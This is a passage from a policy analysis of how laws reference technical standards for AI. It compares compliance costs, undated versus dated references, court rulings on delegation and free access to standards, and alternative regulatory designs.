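The gap between the lowest and highest figures is smaller than it looks. The Commission's estimate per system covers only the extra work on one product at a firm that already has competent processes, while the others cover whole departments or systems built from nothing. A start-up selling its first medical product would pay close to the higher figures. For a firm with fewer than 20 employees, one full-time compliance officer is more than 5% of the staff.

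The interview figures are forecasts, because no firm had yet complied with a finished standard, and the sample was small and not random. The paper's lead author runs an AI testing company, which benefits when firms believe they need help, and sits on the board of the German AI industry association, which benefits from high estimates of the burden. However, the independent study's figures for a quality management system are similar, which makes the interview figures more believable.

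Experience with regulation seems to matter as much as size. Medical technology firms that already followed device law were more confident about the deadline than education firms, which had no comparable rules to build on. Financial technology firms worried that detailed requirements would favour established institutions, as they felt the EU's payment services law had done.

Some of the cost will fall on firms that the law does not cover. Kilian and colleagues expect vendors of lower-risk AI to follow the high-risk standards anyway, to reassure customers and reduce their legal risk. For example, banks could ask for EN 18286 in their contracts with the vendor of a fraud screen. The vendor would then pay to meet a standard that lawmakers chose not to impose on it.

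### Which cost grows with the pace of AI?

None of these estimates separates the cost of initial compliance from the cost of updating, so a comparison needs assumptions. Suppose a new edition of Standard G comes out every two years and costs the vendor €60,000 to adopt, roughly a quarter of the price of a new quality system. That is €30,000 a year. Suppose also that each reassessment of a changed model costs €20,000.

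| Model changes a year | Adopting new editions | Reassessing every change | Reassessing only one unplanned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 4 | €30,000 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| 12 | €30,000 | €240,000 | €20,000 |

A vendor whose model changes once a year spends more on the standard than on reassessments, but with monthly changes the reassessments cost eight times as much as the standard. A plan that covers all but one of the monthly changes removes most of the reassessment cost, though the table leaves out the cost of writing the plan and of the vendor's own tests. For a vendor that updates often, a workable rule on planned changes is worth more than quicker adoption of new editions. Quicker adoption could be worth more to a vendor whose model rarely changes but whose regulators cite different editions.

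### What regulators and standards bodies pay

In its 2021 assessment, the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce the AI Act, depending on what its existing authorities could already do. That is between 27 and 675 people across 27 countries. The range is too wide to help much with a budget, and it covers enforcement in general, with no separate figure for keeping up with new editions of a standard or checking changed models.

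The cost of writing standards is harder to estimate because the experts' employers pay for most of their time. More than 300 experts worked on the European AI standards in early 2025, and over 1,000 more people took part through national committees, according to Kilian and colleagues. If the 300 each gave 15 days a year at €600 a day, their time would cost €2.7 million a year, or about €8.6 million over the 38 months it took to finish EN 18286. The rate and the number of days are guesses, but the total is small compared with what firms expect to spend. Twenty-nine vendors paying €300,000 each for a new quality system would spend more than €8.6 million.

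Spending more on drafting looks like good value, since a clearer or earlier text would save work for every firm that uses it. But the standards bodies' income from sales is under pressure. After the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on free access, ISO and IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright. At €100 to €300 each, the roughly 35 standards planned for the AI Act would cost a firm €3,500 to €10,500 if it had to buy them all. If ISO and IEC lose, firms will save a few thousand euros each, and the standards bodies will need another way to pay for the next edition.

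## Can the law follow a standard automatically as it is revised?

A law can avoid outdated citations by using an undated reference, which spares regulators from adopting each new edition. Nevada's payment card law and the Texas defence for firms that follow NIST's Generative AI Profile already do this, but federal agencies and the European Commission normally cite fixed editions.

### What an undated reference would save

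If OSHA's 1971 forklift rule had cited whatever edition of its design standard was current, all twelve later revisions would have entered the law without rulemaking. This kind of undated reference removes the lawmaker's delay, but it does not shorten the time needed to write a standard, which was 38 months for CEN and CENELEC's EN 18286.

Undated references would also keep sectors on the same edition, provided every sector used them. The rules of the three regulators in the earlier calculation, which shared an edition for only 3 months in every 24, would then share one for all 24.

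Firms also need time to adapt to a new edition. If it took effect on the day of publication, a hospital that had complied the day before could be in breach. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives a business a year to conform after a listed framework changes. A grace period of that kind keeps every sector on one timetable but delays the new requirements by a year.

### Who may change the law?

Suppose the law requires hospitals to follow the latest version of Standard G, and the standard's committee loosens the clause on testing. Every hospital's legal duty becomes weaker, although no legislator or regulator chose to weaken it. The committee members who approved the change may be abroad. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national bodies approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so a country can vote against a revision and still have it become part of its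 law.

American agencies cannot easily create this situation, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes future revisions from any incorporation by reference.

Congress could still write an undated reference into a statute, subject to constitutional limits on delegating power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided. The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company calculated the figures for a telephone subsidy but the Federal Communications Commission had final authority.

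A private body may therefore draft and advise as long as a public one decides. A dated reference meets this condition because an agency has chosen a particular text. An undated reference is harder to defend. Its supporters could argue that the lawmaker accepts each new edition by not repealing the reference. That argument is weaker when repeal is slow, and the forklift rule shows how long an agency can leave a citation unchanged.

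State courts often allow a law to adopt an existing edition of a standard but not future editions, though their rulings differ. Pennsylvania's law on workplace injuries required doctors to rate injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A rating below 50% could limit a worker's benefits to 500 weeks. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck the provision down because the legislature had put no limits on what the association might change or how often.

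Pennsylvania's legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition, in its April 2009 printing. This solved the delegation problem but tied the law to an ageing text, which the association began to update in 2021. New Mexico's Supreme Court had upheld a similar law in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), partly because the association writes its guide for doctors everywhere and not for New Mexico's benefits system. By that reasoning, a state could more safely follow revisions to ISO/IEC 42001 than revisions to a standard written to support one statute.

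Courts may also be more tolerant of safe harbours, which compel no firm to do anything. But the delegation still affects other people. If a revision makes it easier for firms to qualify for protection, a shopper whose card data a firm has lost may no longer be able to recover damages.

### What the EU court requires

In the leading European case, James Elliott Construction bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a building project, and the two companies went to court over whether it met their contract. The contract called for stone that complied with an Irish version of a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written.

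In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because products that meet the standard are presumed to conform. The Court held that this is true even though manufacturers can prove compliance by other means.

Under the ruling, however, the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the stone. The presumption also did not settle whether the seller had kept its contract, because its purpose under the construction law of the time was to let products circulate freely.

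*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues for an even narrower reading of the judgment, in which the phrase about EU law concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's 2024 ruling on access to public documents, which relied on the same idea.

The Court justified giving legal effect to a private text by pointing out that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work on the standard, and that the standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. An undated reference that updates automatically would remove that publication step for every edition after the first.

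Automatic updating would also affect national governments. The Court noted that member states may not add their own requirements to construction products that a harmonised standard covers, and that Germany had already lost a case for doing so. If AI standards worked the same way and updated automatically, a committee could weaken a requirement and none of the 27 governments could add a stricter one to compensate.

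The risk is greater when the law is vague. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) contrasts the draft AI Act with the EU's law on boats, which sets maximum noise levels in decibels. A committee that revises a boat standard can change how engineers measure noise but not how much noise the law allows. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a committee that revises the accuracy standard may in effect decide how many errors patients must tolerate. Galvagna concludes that the Act hands political decisions to standards bodies. The paper draws on few interviews, but its argument rests mainly on the wording of the law.

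A law that cites a dated edition of a standard can still change in effect if that standard cites others without a date. The stone standard required laboratories to measure sulphur by a method in the 1998 edition of another standard, EN 1744-1, which CEN had adopted without any request from the Commission. If that citation had been undated, CEN could have changed the legally relevant test without changing the harmonised standard. A regulator who wants a fixed text also has to check the references inside the standard.

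### Can people read the new edition?

Publishers may want to sell each revision of a standard. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toys, and it refused in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. Kanevskaia summarises the reasoning in *Is it really all about the money?* as being that the standards should be free because they become part of EU law once legislation incorporates them.

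The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN and CENELEC stressed at the time, but the applicants' lawyers predicted the ruling would force a "full reset" of European standardisation (Euronews, 2024).

A tobacco case then widened the right of access. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the ISO method understates what smokers inhale, because the testing machine leaves open the ventilation holes that smokers' fingers cover. On 21 April 2026 the Court ruled in its favour on access, holding that people must be able to consult free of charge the international standards that an EU directive refers to, as IBF Solutions explains.

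The right to free access applies even to standards protected by intellectual property, and the EU would be responsible for the costs, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026) read the judgment as leaving copyright protection untouched. The judgment does weaken one argument in ISO and IEC's lawsuit against the Commission, that the Commission had not considered whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

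Under an undated reference, the EU could be obliged to provide free access to editions that no EU institution had decided to adopt, and it would have to negotiate with the publisher after the text had become law.

American courts have reached a similar result on different grounds. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a model building code enters the public domain as law when a town adopts it. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court denied copyright to the notes in Georgia's official code because legislators were legally their author. The ruling therefore left open whether a text written by a private body keeps its copyright once it becomes law.

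The most relevant ruling is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit may post standards that the law has incorporated, because this is fair use. Publishers keep the copyright and can still sue over other uses. The Pro Codes Act would secure their copyright if they offered free online viewing, but in July 2024 the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a fast-track House vote.

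In the same litigation, the trial judge allowed the non-profit to post 184 standards but not 32 others that differed from the editions cited in law. With an undated reference, each new edition would become law on the day the publisher began to sell it, and so could be posted for free. Publishers that depend on sales would therefore have a reason to revise less often or to oppose such references.

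Governments don't always publish their standards either. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models but did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A state law that required firms to follow "the current federal testing framework" would bind them to a text that their customers could not read.

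### The order to rewrite the NIST framework

A standard written by a public agency avoids the objection to private lawmaking, but it can be revised under political direction. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice that NIST added to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

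An elected government is entitled to change its policy, and NIST had always promised to revise the framework. But in 2023 NIST consulted people before settling the text, whereas in 2025 the White House specified the deletions first. Some of the deletions affect substance, because the 2023 text asks firms to prioritize workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. The instruction does not mention harmful bias, which matters more to a loan applicant, so NIST could keep that part.

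The revision has been slow. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered the 2023 edition and described it as under revision, and the agency's notice still described it that way in August. The instruction has not yet changed any state's law.

If NIST does revise the documents, the effect on each law will depend on how it cites them. Texas law cites the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 risks, including information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If NIST cut any of these, the conditions of the Texas defence would change that day without a vote by the legislature. A state that had cited the 2024 edition would be unaffected, provided it kept a copy.

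Even the name of a standard can change. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A day later, NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page used the new term but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". A new framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), which covers lending, payments and fraud detection, uses the new term throughout, but some other agencies still write "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). A law that cites a framework by title should therefore say whether it also covers the framework's successors.

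Political influence can also be less visible than an order. Officials at the federal centre that develops AI standards and tests were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The article raises concerns about the centre's independence but does not show that anyone has altered a standard. If someone did, a state with an undated reference would adopt the change automatically, with no occasion to check it.

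### A bad edition arrives as fast as a good one

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that one of the methods could contain a back door for whoever had chosen its constants. NIST advised against using that method in 2013, after press reports that the National Security Agency had influenced it, and removed it from the 2015 edition.

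An undated legal reference would have admitted the weak method immediately and dropped it in 2015. A reference fixed to the 2006 edition would also have admitted the method and would still accept it now. An agency that waited 18 months before adopting the 2006 text would have seen the researchers' warning first.

Waiting to adopt a new edition also causes harm, as a rough calculation can show. Suppose nine in ten new editions are improvements, and each improvement prevents 10 units of harm a month across the vendor's three sectors. The tenth is worse than the old text, and the standards body takes 12 months to correct it. Suppose also that a regulator reviews each edition for six months and catches two out of three bad ones.

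On average, the delay allows 0.9 × 6 × 10 = 54 units of harm per edition that an immediate update would have prevented, while the review avoids 0.1 × ⅔ × 12 = 0.8 months of exposure to a bad edition. The review is therefore worthwhile only if a bad edition does more than 54 ÷ 0.8 = 67.5 units of harm a month, nearly seven times what a good one prevents.

| Length of review | Time to correct a bad edition | Monthly harm from a bad edition at which review breaks even |
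|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 67.5 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 33.8 |
| 2 months | 12 months | 22.5 |
| 2 months | 24 months | 11.3 |

Automatic updating does well in the first row, where review is slow and the standards body finds its mistakes quickly. The time needed to find a flaw in an AI standard is probably closer to that in the last row, because an omitted hazard may cause scattered harm that nobody traces to the text. The calculation also assumes that a quick review catches as many bad editions as a slow one, which is doubtful for a long document. Still, a short review looks better than a long one or none.

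### Designs between a fixed text and an automatic one

An agency can keep a list of recognised editions, as the FDA does for device standards, and update it by notice. A banking supervisor could add the 2028 edition of Standard G within a few months, leave out a clause it distrusts, and accept the 2026 edition during a transition. This answers most of the delegation objection because the agency still makes the decision, though the public usually has less say in a notice than in a full rulemaking. Three agencies with separate lists could end up with different requirements again, so the vendor would benefit most if they kept one list or switched editions on the same date.

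An expiry date makes it obvious when a regulator has failed to review a reference. A five-year limit on OSHA's 1971 forklift rule would have forced 11 decisions by now, although officials could have renewed the old citation each time without much thought. The effect depends on who loses if the reference lapses. Firms that stand to lose a safe harbour will press the regulator to finish its review. If a binding rule is due to expire, firms may prefer delay because they would be freed from a duty, and patients may not know they are about to lose a protection. Expiry dates therefore suit safe harbours much better than binding rules.

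Lawmakers can also put the outcome in the law and leave the method open. For example, the EU's fraud limits for card payments apply whatever model a payment firm uses. If a new standard offers a better method, the firm can adopt it immediately. If the standard is flawed, a firm that follows it must still stay within the limit.

This design depends on being able to state and measure the outcome, and wrongly refused loans are not as easy to count as fraud losses. The AI Act uses the same structure, but its outcomes are vaguer and firms that follow the standard are presumed to comply. It therefore gives firms much of the flexibility but provides a weaker check on errors in the standard.

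California, New York and Illinois have chosen another arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use it files a declaration with the state.
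3. The developer then satisfies the state requirement by meeting the federal one, and a breach of the federal one becomes a breach of state law.

In California and New York, this covers only reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois extends it to developers' safety frameworks and independent audits. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, so the clauses are largely preparation for rules that do not exist yet.

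These designations remove duplicated work without letting the federal government rewrite state law directly, because a state official first compares the federal and state texts. The comparison can go out of date, though. If a federal agency weakened a reporting rule after California had accepted it, developers could follow the weaker version until the state acted. California's statute requires its Office of Emergency Services to revoke a designation that no longer meets the test, but this helps only if the office monitors federal changes.

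| Design | Speed | Who decides | Effect of a bad edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated reference, amended by rulemaking | Often years | Agency, after public comment | Stays out unless adopted, then is slow to remove |
| Undated reference | Immediate | Standards body | Reaches every sector at once, and so does the correction |
| Agency list of editions | Months | Agency, usually by notice | Agency can reject the edition or a clause |
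| Dated reference with an expiry date | No later than the expiry date, if the review is genuine | Lawmaker or agency, at each renewal | Lasts until the next review |
| Outcome duty with an optional standard | Firms can move immediately | Lawmaker sets the outcome, firm picks the method | Firm remains liable for the outcome |
| State equivalence clause | Depends on the state agency | State agency, then the developer | State can refuse or revoke recognition |

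An agency list seems the best default for binding requirements such as the hospital's, because it comes closest to a short review that ends in a public decision. The payment firm's safe harbour could keep its undated reference more safely if it also had a grace period, an expiry date and a limit on the share of payments a fraud screen may wrongly block. A careless revision of Standard G could then change the firm's paperwork, but it couldn't excuse a screen that blocks too many honest customers.
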